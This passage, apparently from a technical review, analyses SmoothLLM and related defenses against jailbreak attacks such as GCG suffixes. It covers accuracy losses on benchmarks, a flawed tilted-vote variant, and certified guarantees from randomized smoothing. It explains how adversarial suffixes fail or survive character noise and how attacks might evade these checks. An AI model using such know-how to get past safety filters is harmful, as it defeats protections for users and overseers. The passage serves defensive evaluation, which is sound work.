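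The researchers used 7,556 passages from a reading-comprehension benchmark and three Llama models with 1, 3 and 70 billion parameters. In each passage they scrambled one word of at least ten letters, keeping its first and last letters in place. "Relationship", for example, became "relatinioshp". They varied how many inner letters they scrambled, from none to all, and how many surrounding words they replaced with underscores.

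The score came close to 1 by the final layer when a quarter of the inner letters were scrambled, but reached only about 0.5 when all of them were. Removing the context made almost no difference, even for fully scrambled words. Wang and colleagues conclude that models rely on a word's form and hardly at all on context.

They also found that certain attention heads, the separate units that make up attention, concentrate on the pieces of the scrambled word. In the smallest model, three heads in the last layer did this at every level of scrambling. Total attention to the word's own pieces rose as the scrambling got worse. However, a badly scrambled word probably also has more pieces, which would tend to raise the total anyway.

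In the 70B model, the score for heavily scrambled words fell again in the later layers. Wang and colleagues think that large models reinterpret such a word as something unrelated. But the later layers also help predict the next token, so the fall may only mean that the model predicts a different continuation after a scrambled word. It might predict more misspellings, for instance, as the base models in *Broken Tokens?* did.

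The finding about context covers only the words before the scrambled one, because the score uses the model's state at the scrambled word itself and Llama models process text from left to right. In a real prompt, later words can still help the model interpret the sentence before it answers. Scrambled words of ten letters or more also usually have only one solution, so context can add little. Tsuji and colleagues found signs that models do use context. Many of the typo neurons they identified were in the middle layers, which combine information from the wider text, and attention spread more widely when there was a typo.

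### Does similarity show understanding?

A high cosine similarity does not by itself show that a model understood the word. Wang and colleagues tested their score by scrambling the same word to different degrees and comparing the versions. The version with the lower score usually led to predictions further from those after the intact word, and almost always did when the two degrees of scrambling were far apart. But heavier scrambling would lower the score and change the predictions even if neither caused the other. The test doesn't show whether, among equally scrambled words, the score is higher for those the model understood.

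Busigin and Pinter provide better evidence that a nearly identical score is informative, though only for correctly spelled words cut in two. The model's top prediction for the next token matched its prediction after the intact word 78% of the time for the fifth of words with the highest scores, and 24% of the time for the lowest fifth. They caution, however, that a model could represent the right meaning with a vector that points in another direction.

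Middling similarity scores are hard to interpret. In the same experiments, the state from a badly reconstructed word had an average similarity of about 0.43 to a different word that shared one of its pieces, as "error" and "poor" share "or". A score of 0.5 for a fully scrambled word may therefore mean that the model recovered very little of the word rather than half of it, though the comparison is rough because the models and words were different. Tao and colleagues also found that the arrangement of a model's internal states varied widely between model families and did not correspond to how well the model's output withstood noise. A more direct test is to ask a model a question that it can answer only if it has recovered the word.

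### How often does a scrambled word have two solutions?

Sperduti and Moreo argued that few words become indistinguishable when scrambled, based on a count in the British National Corpus, a collection of about 100 million words of English. They sorted the inner letters of each word alphabetically and checked which words became the same string. Only 1,372 of nearly 1.1 million distinct words, or about 0.12%, matched another word. When they sorted all the letters, including the first and last, 13,904 words did, or 1.27%.

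These percentages count each distinct word once, however common it is. Multiplying the number of colliding words by their average frequency gives about 2.5 million occurrences when the outer letters stay in place, or one in 40 words of ordinary text. With all letters sorted, it gives about 36 million, or more than one word in three. Many of these collisions are harmless because one candidate is very rare, as when "with" collides with "whit".

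To test whether context can resolve the remaining collisions, the researchers blanked out the colliding word in each sentence and had BERT, an older Google model that fills gaps using the text on both sides, choose between the candidates. It chose correctly 96.6% of the time for words with sorted inner letters and 97.0% for fully sorted ones. It did badly on a few pairs, such as "spectre" and "sceptre", where it was right in only 39% of the sentences with "spectre". The rest of each sentence was clean, so the test shows that ordinary context is enough to distinguish most pairs, but a model reading a fully scrambled sentence has less readable context to use.

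Sperduti and Moreo also trained small versions of BERT from scratch on text with sorted letters. On a standard set of language tests, the model trained on clean text averaged 71.2%, the one trained on words with only their inner letters sorted averaged 67.5%, and the one trained on fully sorted words averaged 69.4%. With four times as much training, the inner-letter model reached 70.9%, while the fully sorted model did not improve. Sorting always turns a word into the same new string, so these models could learn the strings as a new vocabulary. Random noise damages a word differently each time, so a model cannot learn each version.

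### Models that read characters directly

If broken tokens cause much of the trouble, a model that reads single characters or bytes (an ordinary English letter takes up one byte of computer storage) should handle misspelled text better. Tao and colleagues gave one character-level model and three ordinary ones the same final training, then tested them on judging how similar two sentences are. With 10% of characters replaced, the character-level model kept 70% of its performance on clean text, while the others kept 49% to 55%. Broken tokens can't explain the 30% that the character-level model lost, because it reads characters one at a time.

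Altıntaş and colleagues trained 14 models that differed only in their tokenizers. The model that read bytes was considerably more robust than those with standard tokenizers, even though it was trained on less text. A model with an unusual tokenizer called TokenMonster, which looks ahead and revises its token boundaries, was too, so a model can become more robust without reading bytes.

Other recent results are less relevant to noise. In *From Bytes to Ideas* (2025), a byte-level model spelled words correctly 97.3% of the time and a comparable token-based model did so 91.5% of the time, so token-based models also learn a good deal about the letters inside their tokens. In *One Byte, One Token* (2026), a 27-billion-parameter model converted to read bytes got better at manipulating characters, especially Chinese ones, but lost some of its knowledge about them. In *Going Deeper With Memories*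 (2026), two byte-level designs averaged 29.0% and 27.7% across clean and damaged versions of a four-option test. These scores are too close to the 25% expected from guessing to show much about robustness.

Most models still use tokens mainly because tokens require less computation. According to *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026), character-level models can match token-based ones trained on the same data, but they have to process much longer sequences. The converted 27B model's output had two to four times as many bytes as the original's had tokens.

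A different design processes text as an image, which is closer to what human eyes receive. *Enhancing Robustness of Autoregressive Language Models against Orthographic Attacks via Pixel-based Approach* (2025) compared such a model with a token-based one using perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Character noise raised the image-based model's perplexity to 1.4 times its value on clean text, and the token-based model's to 43 times.

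A model that reads characters could both help and hurt a perturbation defense. It should read noisy benign prompts more accurately. But if noise disables GCG suffixes partly by breaking their tokens, a suffix optimized against a byte-level model might also keep working under more noise.

### Comparison with human readers

Human readers tolerate transposed letters, but a token-based model has no built-in equivalent of this tolerance, since "jugde" and "jupte" may both reach it as unfamiliar sequences of tokens. This may be why transpositions hurt some models less than wrong-key typos do, and hurt others more. A model can learn how "jugde" relates to "judge" from its training text, but it needs many examples to infer a relationship that a person can see on the page.

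Wang and colleagues draw a different contrast, in which people switch flexibly between a word's form and its context while models keep to a fixed pattern of attention to form. However, they tested no people, and they describe human reading as matching whole word shapes, an account that Pelli's experiments with faint words had already refuted. The evidence that people weigh context is strong, but it comes mainly from experiments on how they interpret whole sentences. The models' score came from a single position inside the network, so it is hard to compare with the results of those experiments.

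People also go back to earlier words when they get stuck, as the readers at Durham did. A left-to-right model cannot revise its internal state for an earlier word, but it can rewrite the sentence in correctly spelled tokens before solving the problem, which is probably the closest it comes to rereading.

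## What does random perturbation cost on harmless prompts?

SmoothLLM makes models noticeably worse at answering harmless questions, even at noise levels well below 10%. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning where guessing would score 50%, changing 5% of the characters lowered Llama 2's accuracy from 76.7% to 64.3%. Accuracy would probably fall further for users, because the researchers seem to have combined the answers from several noisy copies of each question, which the published algorithm doesn't do.

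### Accuracy on three question sets

Robey and colleagues measured how random perturbation affects the performance of Llama 2 and Vicuna on three sets of questions. In PIQA, the model chooses between two ways of doing a household task. In OpenBookQA, it answers elementary science questions with four options, and in ToxiGen, it judges whether a statement about a minority group is toxic. The researchers used replacement and patch noise at q = 2% and 5%, with 2, 6, 10 or 20 copies. The table shows the PIQA scores for 2 and 20 copies.

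| Model and noise | No defense | 2% noise, 2 copies | 2% noise, 20 copies | 5% noise, 2 copies | 5% noise, 20 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, replacement | 76.7% | 63.0% | 69.2% | 55.1% | 64.3% |
| Llama 2, patch | 76.7% | 66.2% | 72.6% | 58.0% | 70.3% |
| Vicuna, replacement | 77.4% | 65.3% | 70.7% | 58.8% | 66.1% |
| Vicuna, patch | 77.4% | 68.8% | 73.2% | 60.2% | 71.9% |

Patch noise did less harm, probably because it concentrates the damage in one or two words.

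The paper describes the trade-off with patches as more favorable, but patches also gave Vicuna the least protection against GCG. The main text shows only the patch scores for PIQA, although the paper's strongest results against GCG come from replacement noise. With 5% noise and 20 copies, replacement lowered both models' scores by about twice as many points as patches did.

### How much is left above guessing?

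A model that guesses still gets half of the PIQA questions right, so the raw scores understate the damage. A fairer measure is the share of the model's advantage over guessing that survives:

(defended score − guessing) / (undefended score − guessing)

For Llama 2 with 5% replacement noise and 20 copies, this is (64.3 − 50) / (76.7 − 50), or 54%. The table gives the same measure for the other results with 20 copies.

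| Noise | PIQA, Llama 2 | PIQA, Vicuna | OpenBookQA, Llama 2 | OpenBookQA, Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement, 2% | 72% | 76% | 82% | 69% |
| Patch, 2% | 85% | 85% | 75% | 79% |
| Replacement, 5% | 54% | 59% | 0% | 0% |
| Patch, 5% | 76% | 80% | 7% | 10% |

Robey and colleagues call the scores with and without the defense "particularly close" on OpenBookQA and ToxiGen. On OpenBookQA, 5% replacement noise lowered Llama 2's score from 33.8% to 24.8% and Vicuna's from 33.1% to 23.2%. Guessing scores 25%, so the noise erased both models' advantage over chance, even though these drops of nine or ten points are smaller than the PIQA losses. The standard test has only 500 questions, so guessing could easily score between 21% and 29%. Every OpenBookQA score at 5% noise, for both models and both kinds of noise, is in that range.

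The ToxiGen scores did stay close, but they can't show whether noise makes the models worse at the task, because the models barely beat chance without it. With no defense, Llama 2 scored 51.6% and Vicuna 52.9%, while random guessing would score 50%.

PIQA is therefore the only one of the three on which the models started well above chance. The abstract of the version Robey and colleagues published in 2025 still calls the trade-off "small, though non-negligible". That is reasonable for patch noise at 2%, but not for replacement noise at 5%.

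### Why would more copies give better answers?

With 5% replacement noise, Llama 2's PIQA score rose from 55.1% with two copies of each prompt to 64.3% with twenty. Adding copies should make almost no difference to accuracy, because the majority vote is only on whether the answers are jailbroken, not on which answer is right. Robey and colleagues, however, find the increase intuitive because more copies give a better estimate of the majority vote.

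The researchers do not say how they scored the question sets. They most likely took a vote on the answer itself or averaged the model's preferences across the copies. Either method would produce the improvement, but neither is the defense they propose. The code Robey and colleagues released returns a random answer from the winning side, as the paper describes, and includes no script for the question sets.

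If the copies did vote on the answer, the two-copy scores show what a user of the published algorithm would get. Let p be the chance that a single noisy copy leads to the right answer. With two copies and two options, the vote is right if both copies are right, and right half the time if they disagree and a random choice breaks the tie:

p² + ½ × 2p(1 − p) = p

On that reading, the two-copy score is the same as the score for a single copy. With 5% replacement noise, the user would have a 55.1% chance of a right answer from Llama 2 and 58.8% from Vicuna, however many copies the defense makes. Llama 2 would keep 19% of its advantage over guessing, and Vicuna 32%. Noise of 2% would remove about half of the advantage for Llama 2 and 44% for Vicuna. If the researchers averaged preferences instead, a single copy would probably do slightly worse than these figures.

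Using more copies did not help on OpenBookQA at 5% noise. This fits the same explanation, because voting can only amplify an advantage that the individual copies still have.

### Accuracy tests with mild noise, defense tests with heavy noise

Robey and colleagues tested a wider range of noise levels on a fourth benchmark, which measures how well a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words. The benchmark has 541 prompts, according to *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026), which also uses it. One score counts the individual instructions the model followed, and a stricter one counts the prompts in which it followed every instruction. With ten copies, both scores fell roughly linearly as q increased. Robey and colleagues call the loss manageable for q up to 5% and acknowledge that performance degrades at higher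 levels.

Many of their results against attacks come from those higher levels. According to the DebugML blog post, insertion and replacement noise bring GCG's success rate below 1% on Llama 2 at around eight copies and 15% noise. The paper's comparison of two-copy defenses uses 10% noise. At 5%, the paper reports only that the attack success rate falls by at least half, though on the later JBB-Behaviors benchmark, ten copies with 5% noise brought GCG's success rate down to 1% on Vicuna. This JBB-Behaviors result is the fairest comparison for the PIQA losses because the noise level is the same.

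People who install the defense are likely to get more noise than the question-answering tests used. The researchers' released code defaults to 10% replacement noise with ten copies. PandaGuard's *Source code for panda_guard.role.defenses.smoothllm*, part of a later toolkit for testing defenses, defaults to the same noise with three copies. The paper doesn't report PIQA or OpenBookQA scores at 10%, but at 5% replacement noise Llama 2 and Vicuna already scored so low on both tests that more noise could not lower their scores much. Newer models should handle noise better, but how much better is uncertain, since even GPT-5.4 loses accuracy when one word in ten contains a typo.

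### The incoherency threshold

Robey and colleagues recognize an upper limit on the noise, the incoherency threshold, beyond which the model replies that the prompt makes no sense and the keyword judge wrongly counts the reply as a jailbreak. In their example, a request for a website for cheating on exams, 20% replacement noise turned the end of the request into "chert on exaL". Changing one letter had replaced "cheat", the word that made the request objectionable, with the name of a rock. Instead of refusing, the model replied that the prompt contained "unrelated words and symbols".

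This example does not show how much noise makes a harmless prompt incoherent. More than half of the average attacked prompt was a meaningless suffix before the defense added noise, so "unrelated words and symbols" would have been a fair description even then. A harmless prompt has no such suffix and might stay coherent at the same noise level.

The accuracy figures do not fit the word "threshold", which also suggests that a prompt is safe until it reaches a certain amount of damage. On PIQA the models lost accuracy at 2% noise, and on instruction following the decline was gradual. A model will misread some questions and answer them with no sign of trouble long before it responds that a prompt makes no sense. This is worse for the user than being told the prompt is unclear, because then they would at least know to ask again.

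The keyword judge does not help with either kind of failure. It labels any reply without refusal phrases "jailbroken", whether that reply is a good answer to a harmless question, a confused reply or a wrong answer. The vote therefore excludes the occasional copy that led to an apology, but it cannot separate useful answers from useless ones.

### The tilted vote

Robey and colleagues propose a variant of SmoothLLM that would avoid degrading answers for honest users. Its verdict is "jailbroken" only if the share of jailbroken copies exceeds (N − 1)/N, which means all N copies must be jailbroken. Otherwise, the model answers the original prompt without any noise. They report that this variant matched the undefended model on instruction following at every noise level and resisted attacks about as well as ordinary SmoothLLM.

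If the judge recognizes that the answers to a harmless prompt are harmless, the user gets an answer to exactly what they typed. This would require a better judge than the keyword list, which would often label all ten answers to a harmless prompt "jailbroken". The user would then receive an answer to a noisy copy of the prompt.

The second result cannot come from the procedure as the paper describes it. If noise disables the suffix in 80% of copies of a GCG prompt that works on the undefended model, the chance that all ten copies are jailbroken is about one in ten million, so the verdict is almost always "not jailbroken". The model then answers the original prompt, whose suffix is intact, and produces the harmful answer. In the rare case where all ten copies are jailbroken, the defense returns one of those harmful answers, so the attack still succeeds.

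Apart from random variation in the model's answers, this variant's attack success rate should therefore be at least as high as with no defense, but the reported rates on JBB-Behaviors are much lower.

| Attack and model | No defense | Ordinary SmoothLLM | Tilted vote, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, Vicuna | 58% | 1% | 0% |
| GCG, GPT-3.5 | 34% | 1% | 2% |
| PAIR, Vicuna | 82% | 47% | 43% |
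| PAIR, GPT-3.5 | 76% | 12% | 10% |
| PAIR, GPT-4 | 50% | 25% | 25% |

One possible explanation is that the researchers counted only the prompts with a "jailbroken" verdict and did not judge the answers to the original prompts. That would give rates close to those of ordinary SmoothLLM. They may also have run something different from what they described. Robey's dissertation repeats the description unchanged, and the released code contains only the ordinary version.

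Moving the threshold would not fix the variant, because when the noise works as intended, the copies of an attack look safe and the variant sends the model the intact attack. A workable version would have to refuse if the model refused the noisy copies, and answer the original prompt only if the model gave the copies harmless answers. This might keep most of the protection against GCG, whose broken suffixes usually leave a plain harmful request for the model to refuse. It would fail against an attack whose noisy copies drew vague or confused replies instead of refusals. Until someone tests such a version, there is no good evidence that SmoothLLM can avoid giving honest users worse answers by responding to the clean prompt.

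### Later measurements

Independent tests have found smaller performance losses, but they mostly measured things other than whether the answers were right. *SoK* (2026) compares 15 defenses, mainly on Llama 3.1 8B. In its tests, SmoothLLM lowered accuracy from 94.43% to 90.67% and raised the refusal rate on harmless prompts from 8% to 10%.

"Accuracy" in this comparison appears to mean answering harmless prompts and refusing harmful ones. The figures fit XSTest, which has 250 harmless prompts that can sound dangerous, such as a question about killing a computer process, and 200 harmful ones. If this reading is right, SmoothLLM made the model refuse about 25 harmless prompts instead of 20, a difference that could be chance. But the model also gave harmful answers to 16 harmful prompts instead of 5, which is unlikely to be chance. Most of the lost accuracy would then come from harmful requests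 that the model no longer refused once they were misspelled, so the drop is weak evidence that SmoothLLM makes the model less useful to honest users.

SmoothLLM still did much better on harmless prompts than some alternatives. In the same comparison, Erase-and-Check, which deletes parts of a prompt and tests what remains, produced no harmful answers but refused 46.8% of harmless prompts. A user who mainly wants to avoid needless refusals has reason to prefer SmoothLLM, if its answers are also correct.

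*You Can't Eat Your Cake and Have It Too* (2025) found no loss in correct answers. Llama 2 scored 31% both with no defense and with one labeled "S-LM", which appears to be SmoothLLM. Two defenses that edit the prompt in other ways lowered the score to 2% and 3%. But a starting score of 31% leaves little room for a moderate loss to show, especially if the questions were multiple-choice. ToxiGen has the same problem in a more extreme form.

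### Prompts in which every character counts

Short questions about everyday life are probably the easiest prompts for the defense to handle, because a reader can guess most damaged words. But many prompts contain details that nobody can guess. At 5% noise, a ten-digit phone number stays intact in 60% of copies and a 30-character web address in 21%. A math problem with three two-digit numbers keeps all six digits in 74% of copies at 5% noise and 53% at 10%. Since the user receives the answer to one copy, a model that solves every clean problem could give the wrong answer about a quarter of the time at 5% noise, unless the prompt stated the numbers twice.

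Noise in code causes a further problem when the user wants help finding errors. At 5% noise, a program of 1,000 characters has about 50 wrong characters. A model asked to find a bug must then distinguish the real one from the errors that the defense added. Similarly, a model asked to proofread a letter reports misspellings that the user never made.

Longer prompts give the model more context for repairing damaged words, and they often repeat important names and facts. But a longer prompt doesn't make any particular detail less likely to be damaged, and questions about long documents often depend on many details. If an answer requires ten details of five characters each, all ten stay intact in only 8% of copies at 5% noise. The model could repair many of the damaged words from context, but probably not the dates, prices or account numbers.

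### Running cost

SmoothLLM also calls the model N times for every prompt. On a single graphics card, running time grows more slowly than N because the card can process many copies at once. With replacement noise, Vicuna took 3.66 seconds per prompt with two copies and 4.21 with ten. Llama 2, on a slower card, took 3.30 and 4.36 seconds.

Those times were measured on a research machine with spare capacity. A busy service fills its hardware with other users' requests, so running ten copies takes roughly ten times the computing power of running one. A developer who pays by the token would pay about ten times as much, and the bill grows further if the model writes out long reasoning before each answer. Using a language model as the judge adds another N calls.

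The defense adds model calls to every prompt, and nearly all prompts are harmless. With ten copies, it makes nine extra calls per prompt. Robey and colleagues argue that this takes little computation compared with the attack, since GCG makes about 256,000 queries and takes an hour and a half or more to find one suffix. But the attacker does that work once per suffix, and the defender will have made as many extra calls after about 28,000 prompts. The defender's calls also take more computation, because each one generates an answer, whereas GCG only has to compute how likely the model is to begin its answer with a certain phrase.

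SmoothLLM also adds a delay that faster hardware can only partly remove. Chatbots normally show an answer word by word as the model writes it, but SmoothLLM can't choose which answer to show until the judge has labeled the answers to all the copies.

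## What do the certified guarantees guarantee?

A certified guarantee is a mathematical proof that a defense works under stated conditions, even against untried attacks. SmoothLLM's guarantee holds only if adversarial suffixes are as fragile as its proof assumes. Other researchers calculate guarantees from how often a model gives each answer on noisy copies of a prompt. These guarantees assume nothing about attacks, but they cover only a few changed words. Covering more takes so much noise that little of the prompt stays readable.

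### SmoothLLM's guarantee

Robey and colleagues assume that a suffix is k-unstable, meaning that the attack fails exactly when k or more of the suffix's characters change. From this they calculate the defense success probability, the chance that SmoothLLM does not return a jailbroken answer. They first calculate α, the chance that a single noisy copy is safe, and then the chance that the vote is correct.

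Suppose a prompt has m characters, m_S of them in the suffix, and the defense replaces M characters at random. The chance that exactly i of the replacements fall in the suffix is

P(i) = C(m_S, i) · C(m − m_S, M − i) / C(m, M),

where C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r things from n. The numerator counts the choices that put i replacements in the suffix and the other M − i in the request. The denominator counts all possible choices. Adding up P(i) for every i from k upward gives α, apart from a small correction because one random character in 100 is the same as the one it replaces.

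The preprint, including its June 2024 revision, mistakenly has C(M, i) as the first factor instead of C(m_S, i). For example, if a prompt has five characters, three of them in the suffix, and the defense replaces two, both fall in the suffix in 3 of the 10 possible choices, but the preprint's formula gives 1 in 10. For the average attacked prompt at 10% noise, the formula's probabilities for all values of i add up to about 0.00002 instead of 1. The paper's charts show high success probabilities, which that formula could not produce, so the researchers probably calculated them correctly and made the mistake only in writing up the proof.

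The vote goes the right way if at least half of the N copies are safe, since a tie counts as "not jailbroken". The defense success probability is therefore

DSP = Σ C(N, t) · α^t · (1 − α)^(N − t),

where t runs from N/2, rounded up, to N. The table applies both steps to the average attacked prompt for Llama 2, which has 168 characters, 95 of them in the suffix.

| Changes needed to break the attack (k) | 5% noise, one copy safe (α) | 5% noise, ten copies (DSP) | 10% noise, one copy safe (α) | 10% noise, ten copies (DSP) |
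|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.6% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 5 | 49.9% | 62% | 99.1% | over 99.9% |
| 8 | 0.8% | under 0.1% | 78% | 99% |

At 5% noise the defense replaces eight characters, of which four or five usually fall in the suffix. That is enough if two changes break the attack, but if eight are needed, every replacement has to fall in the suffix. The guarantee depends almost entirely on k, the number of changes needed to break the attack. Robey and colleagues calculated the probability for k = 2, 5 and 8 but did not measure k for individual suffixes, so we can't tell from the formula alone how well SmoothLLM protects against a real suffix.

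They also write that the probability rises with the noise level and the number of copies, but more copies can lower it. With k = 5 and 5% noise, the probability falls from 75% with two copies to 62% with ten and 59% with twenty. It is higher with two copies only because a tie counts as safe.

The effect is stronger when α is clearly below one half. If a single copy is safe with probability 0.4, ten copies give about 37% protection and a hundred give about 3%. A developer who doesn't know whether α is above one half therefore can't tell whether extra copies strengthen or weaken the defense.

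Patch noise has a weaker guarantee because a patch can miss the suffix. At 10% noise, a 16-character patch can start in 153 places in the average prompt, and in 58 of those (38%) it falls entirely within the request. If the attack fails after eight changes, ten copies with patch noise give about 79% protection, compared with 99% for replacement noise.

The k-unstable assumption requires every string that differs from the suffix in k or more places to fail. If two suffixes of the same length both work for one request and differ in at least k places, neither is k-unstable. Random noise will almost never turn one working suffix into another, so this hardly matters in practice, but the assumption can't be literally true of a model with many weak points.

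The guarantee also depends on the model still refusing harmful requests after noise is added, which k-instability does not cover. If the noise breaks the suffix but also keeps the model from recognizing the request as harmful, the formula counts the copy as safe when it may not be.

### When attacks fail gradually

Adarsh Kumarappan and Ayushi Mehrotra tested the sharp threshold in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*. They started from 500 harmful prompts, attacked 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna, and measured how often the attacks still worked as they changed more characters. The success rate did not drop to zero at any particular number of changes. It fell along a curve of the form

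success rate ≈ a · e^(−bk) + c,

where k is the number of changed characters and c is a floor that the rate approaches but does not go below. For GCG on Llama 2 with replacement noise, a was 0.292, b was 0.376 and c was 0.013. On this curve, GCG succeeds 10.8% of the time after three changes, 4.4% after six and 2.0% after ten.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra suggest that an attack depends on a few critical characters. If each change has the same chance p of hitting one, the attack survives i changes with probability (1 − p)^i, which gives an exponential curve. The fitted value of b corresponds to a p of about 31% per replaced character.

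They replace k-instability with a looser condition. A suffix is (k, ε)-unstable if the attack succeeds with probability at most ε once the noise has changed at least k of its characters. The chance that a single copy is safe is then at least

α ≥ (1 − ε) · P(at least k changes in the suffix).

In their worked example, an organization wants at least 95% protection for Llama 2 against GCG and accepts ε = 0.05. The fitted attack success rate falls below 5% after 5.49 character changes, so they set k = 6. The prompt has 240 characters, 100 of them in the suffix, and 10% noise replaces 24 characters.

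On average, ten of the 24 replacements fall in the suffix, and at least six fall there in 97.8% of copies. A single copy is therefore safe with probability at least 0.95 × 0.978, or 92.9%. Kumarappan and Mehrotra say that ten copies are typically enough to reach the 95% target. Their formula already gives 99.5% with two copies, and 99.998% with ten.

The last figure is probably much too optimistic, because the formula treats ε as an independent 5% risk for each copy. Kumarappan and Mehrotra estimated ε from an average over many prompts, and the same average could arise if 5% of suffixes still worked despite almost any noise and the rest always failed. Those 5% would jailbreak nearly every copy, so protection across all prompts would stay near 95% no matter how many copies voted.

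The averaged curve also can't show that individual suffixes fail gradually, because it would decline smoothly even if each suffix had a sharp threshold, as long as the thresholds varied. The data do rule out a single small k that fits every suffix, which is enough to undermine a guarantee based on one value of k.

The suffixes that matter to an attacker may also withstand noise better than the average suffix. If the fitted curve holds down to zero changes, GCG succeeded on only about 30% of the prompts before the researchers added noise. A 4.4% success rate after six changes would then mean that about one in seven working suffixes survived.

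The fitted curve for patch noise, with a = 0.165, b = 0.112 and c = 0.043, falls below 5% only after 28 changes. The example's patches would be 24 characters long, so the organization could not get its guarantee with them.

Both k and ε describe the attacks that the researchers measured. A suffix designed to survive noise could change both values, and the proof would still be correct but would no longer apply. The attacks that Robey and colleagues designed this way against SmoothLLM were no stronger than ordinary GCG, which is encouraging but is evidence from only one kind of attack. Kumarappan and Mehrotra recommend refitting the curve for each model and attack, so their result is closer to a forecast than to a worst-case guarantee.

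### Guarantees from the votes themselves

Randomized smoothing can give guarantees that do not assume fragile attacks. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter developed the best-known version for images in 2019. They added random amounts drawn from a bell curve to an image's pixel values and took a vote over the labels that a classifier gave to many noisy copies. A small change to the image shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so it can change only a limited share of the votes. If the winning label leads by enough, no change of that size can overturn it.

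*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) points out that this kind of noise is not well defined for text. One can add 0.1 to a pixel's brightness but not to the word "heater". Guarantees for text therefore use noise that masks or replaces whole tokens or characters, and they measure an attack by how many tokens or characters it changes. The certified radius is the largest number of changes for which the decision provably stays the same.

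Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, derive such guarantees for a safety detector, a model that decides whether a prompt is harmful. The detector judges many noisy copies of a prompt, and a smoothed detector flags the prompt if the average verdict is above some threshold. Let p_A be the share of noisy copies of the original harmful request that the detector flags. The guarantee limits how far this share can fall when an attacker changes d tokens.

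Masking is the simplest case. Each token independently has a chance β of disappearing behind a blank. With probability β^d, the blanks hide all d of the changed tokens, and the copy looks exactly like a noisy copy of the original request. In the remaining copies at least one changed token is visible, and in the worst case the detector misses all of those. The share of flagged copies is therefore at least

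p_A − (1 − β^d).

If the detector flags every noisy copy of the original request, p_A is 1 and the guaranteed share is β^d. A majority vote is then guaranteed to still flag the request after d changes only if β^d ≥ 1/2. The table shows what this means for a request of twelve one-token words, such as the earlier request for an email to a landlord.

| Masking rate (β) | Changed tokens certified | Words still visible, on average |
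|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 10.8 |
| 50% | 1 | 6.0 |
| 80% | 3 | 2.4 |
| 90% | 6 | 1.2 |
| 95% | 13 | 0.6 |

Masking 10% of the tokens in each copy of a request gives no guarantee, because a changed token stays visible in nine copies out of ten. Masking 90% gives a guarantee against up to six changed tokens, but it leaves an average of about one word of the request visible, and 28% of copies have no visible words. A guarantee against 20 changed tokens would require masking about 97%.

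The certificate thus conflicts with preserving meaning, because noise that hides the attacker's changes hides the user's words at the same rate. The unanimous vote in the table is also unrealistic at high noise rates, because the detector would have to flag even copies that are entirely blank, and such a detector will flag harmless prompts too.

### Why SmoothLLM's ten copies certify nothing

Random replacement gives similar results to masking. Chen and colleagues find the worst case by treating it as a knapsack problem, which asks how best to fill a bag with items of different weights and values. Each item is a possible noisy copy. Its weight is how often the noise produces that copy from the original prompt, and its value is how often the noise produces it from the attacked prompt. The worst possible detector flags copies that make up a share p_A of the total weight and have as little total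 value as possible.

Suppose an attacker changes one character of a prompt, and random noise then gives each character a 10% chance of turning into one of the 99 others. The attacker's character survives in 90% of the noisy copies of the attacked prompt. Noise produces the same character in that position in only about 0.1% of the noisy copies of the original. A detector that failed whenever this character appeared in that position would lose about 0.1% of the votes on the original prompt but 90% of the votes on the attacked one.

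To rule this out under a majority vote, the detector has to flag at least 99.94% of the original's noisy copies. Showing that with 99% confidence takes about 8,200 copies, all of them flagged. If only ten copies are tested and all are flagged, the share is at least 63% at the same confidence. At its usual settings, SmoothLLM therefore can't certify robustness to even a one-character change this way, and a typical GCG suffix adds about 100 characters.

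Real detectors are unlikely to fail in this worst-case pattern, so they may withstand many more changes than the certificates cover. But Chen and colleagues prove that no method can give a stronger guarantee from p_A alone, because a detector with exactly that pattern would fit the same votes. They suggest adding information about how the detector behaves on other prompts, which would rule out some of the worst patterns but make the calculation harder.

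### How many changes can researchers certify?

Chen and colleagues calculated certified radii for 50 harmful requests from AdvBench, the collection of mostly short requests that GCG's creators assembled. They instructed four language models to act as safety detectors and estimated p_A from a million noisy copies of each request. The table shows the average radii with 10% noise when the attacker can change any part of the request.

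| Detector | Masked tokens | Randomly replaced tokens | Randomly replaced characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 1.00 tokens | 1.02 tokens | 2.25 characters |
| Llama 2 7B | 1.92 tokens | 1.86 tokens | 3.24 characters |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.82 tokens | 1.54 tokens | 3.16 characters |
| GPT-4o | 2.00 tokens | 2.02 tokens | 3.84 characters |

For GPT-4o with randomly replaced tokens, the smoothed detector provably keeps flagging the average request after any change of about two tokens. The researchers label the last column SmoothLLM because it uses the same kind of noise, but that column also describes a detector's verdict on the prompt, whereas SmoothLLM votes on the model's answers.

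These radii are consistent with the calculation that 10% masking certifies nothing, because that calculation used a threshold of one half, while Chen and colleagues used 0.000046. With a detector that answers only yes or no, their system flags a prompt if about one noisy copy in 22,000 looks harmful. With 10% masking and a nearly unanimous vote, the guaranteed share of harmful-looking copies is about 0.0001 after four changes, which is above this threshold, but falls below it after five. Four tokens is therefore the most that this setting can certify. When the researchers made the requests up to five times longer by repeating them, the average radius leveled off at just under four.

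In a check on six of the configurations, raising the threshold to 0.1 or 0.5 reduced the average radius to zero. The positive results depend on the system flagging a prompt on very little evidence.

The system flags a prompt if as few as one in 22,000 of its noisy versions looks harmful. This could be a problem for honest users, because noise occasionally changes a harmless prompt's meaning, for example by turning "polite" into "police". Chen and colleagues chose the threshold by testing harmless prompts from a standard benchmark, but they caution that this does not independently measure how often the system would raise false alarms in general use.

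The low threshold also means the system needs a lot of computation. If exactly one copy in 22,000 looks harmful, a service would have to examine about 65,000 copies of a prompt to have a 95% chance of finding one that does. Computing the certificates from 10,000 copies instead of a million lowered the average radius for masking from 1.64 to 1.39 tokens, because a smaller sample leaves more doubt about p_A. Each certificate has a confidence level of 99%, so across 50 requests the chance that at least one radius is too large could be up to about 40%.

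### The larger radius for suffixes

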